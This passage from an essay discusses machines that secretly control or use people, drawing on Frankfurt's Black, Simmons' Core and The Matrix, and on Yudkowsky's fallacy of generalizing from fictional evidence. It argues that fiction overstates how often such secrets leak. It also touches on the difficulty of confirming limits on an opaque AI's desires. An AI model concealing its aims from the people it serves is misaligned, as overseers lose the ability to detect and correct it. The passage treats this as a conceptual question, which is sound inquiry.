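The remaining possibility is to build a machine that could never want to interfere. Sparrow wonders whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, or as truly intelligent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Luck seems right, but Sparrow has a more practical worry that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of human interests might go on serving it after people had come to see their interests differently. The farmers would also have to confirm that the limit existed in a mind they didn't understand. If they couldn't, they would be back to estimating how likely the machine was to leave them alone.

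### Why secrets in stories leak

Readers know about Black because Frankfurt tells them, and they know about the Core in *The Fall of Hyperion* because Simmons has a character discover its secret. If neither the characters nor the reader had learned that secret, the novel would have been about ordinary travel between planets. A concealment that never fails gives a writer no plot, so in nearly all published cases of hidden masters, the concealment fails.

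Suppose that machines secretly use people in a hundred imaginary worlds, that the secret gets out in only ten, and that novelists write about those ten. Someone who learned about hidden masters from these novels would expect the secret to come out every time. She might also expect a warning, like the repeated cat Neo sees in The Matrix, and feel reassured when she didn't get one. Machines that sincerely leave people alone are as hard to write a thriller about as machines whose secret never gets out, so both are missing from the novels. The number of fictional machines with a secret therefore doesn't show how often real ones would have one.

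Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a broader complaint in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Although few people think *The Matrix* is a prophecy, he noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered with films, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story, and traces its name to a talk he gave in 2003.

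Yudkowsky argues that even a careful writer isn't forecasting. A forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes or admit that she doesn't know, but a storyteller has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, and each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. He makes fun of the idea of a story written like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

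Yudkowsky thinks most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the few possibilities that deserve attention. He calls the idea that AIs will put people in capsules, as they do in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one among about 10³⁰. The first 98 bits reduce them to four. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will do this has skipped those 98 bits and is arguing only about the last two.

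Yudkowsky's essay also acknowledges that it seems wasteful to throw away the work science fiction writers have done in imagining the future. He thinks the waste is worth it, because borrowed images stop people from thinking for themselves. The zoo hypothesis suggests that he is too strict. According to Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024), Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) had advanced races watching younger ones without interfering, 36 years before Ball's paper. The novel described a possibility that astronomers could later discuss and, in some versions, test, though it was not evidence that such watchers exist.

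An invented case can also refute a general claim, however unlikely the case is. Zion is a counterexample to the claim that people who have escaped the machines and built their own city must be free of them. Frankfurt used Jones in the same way, and his argument does not depend on how many people have someone like Black ready to intervene. Zion does not show how often people who escape are still not free, and a council that wanted to know that would have to study its own machine.
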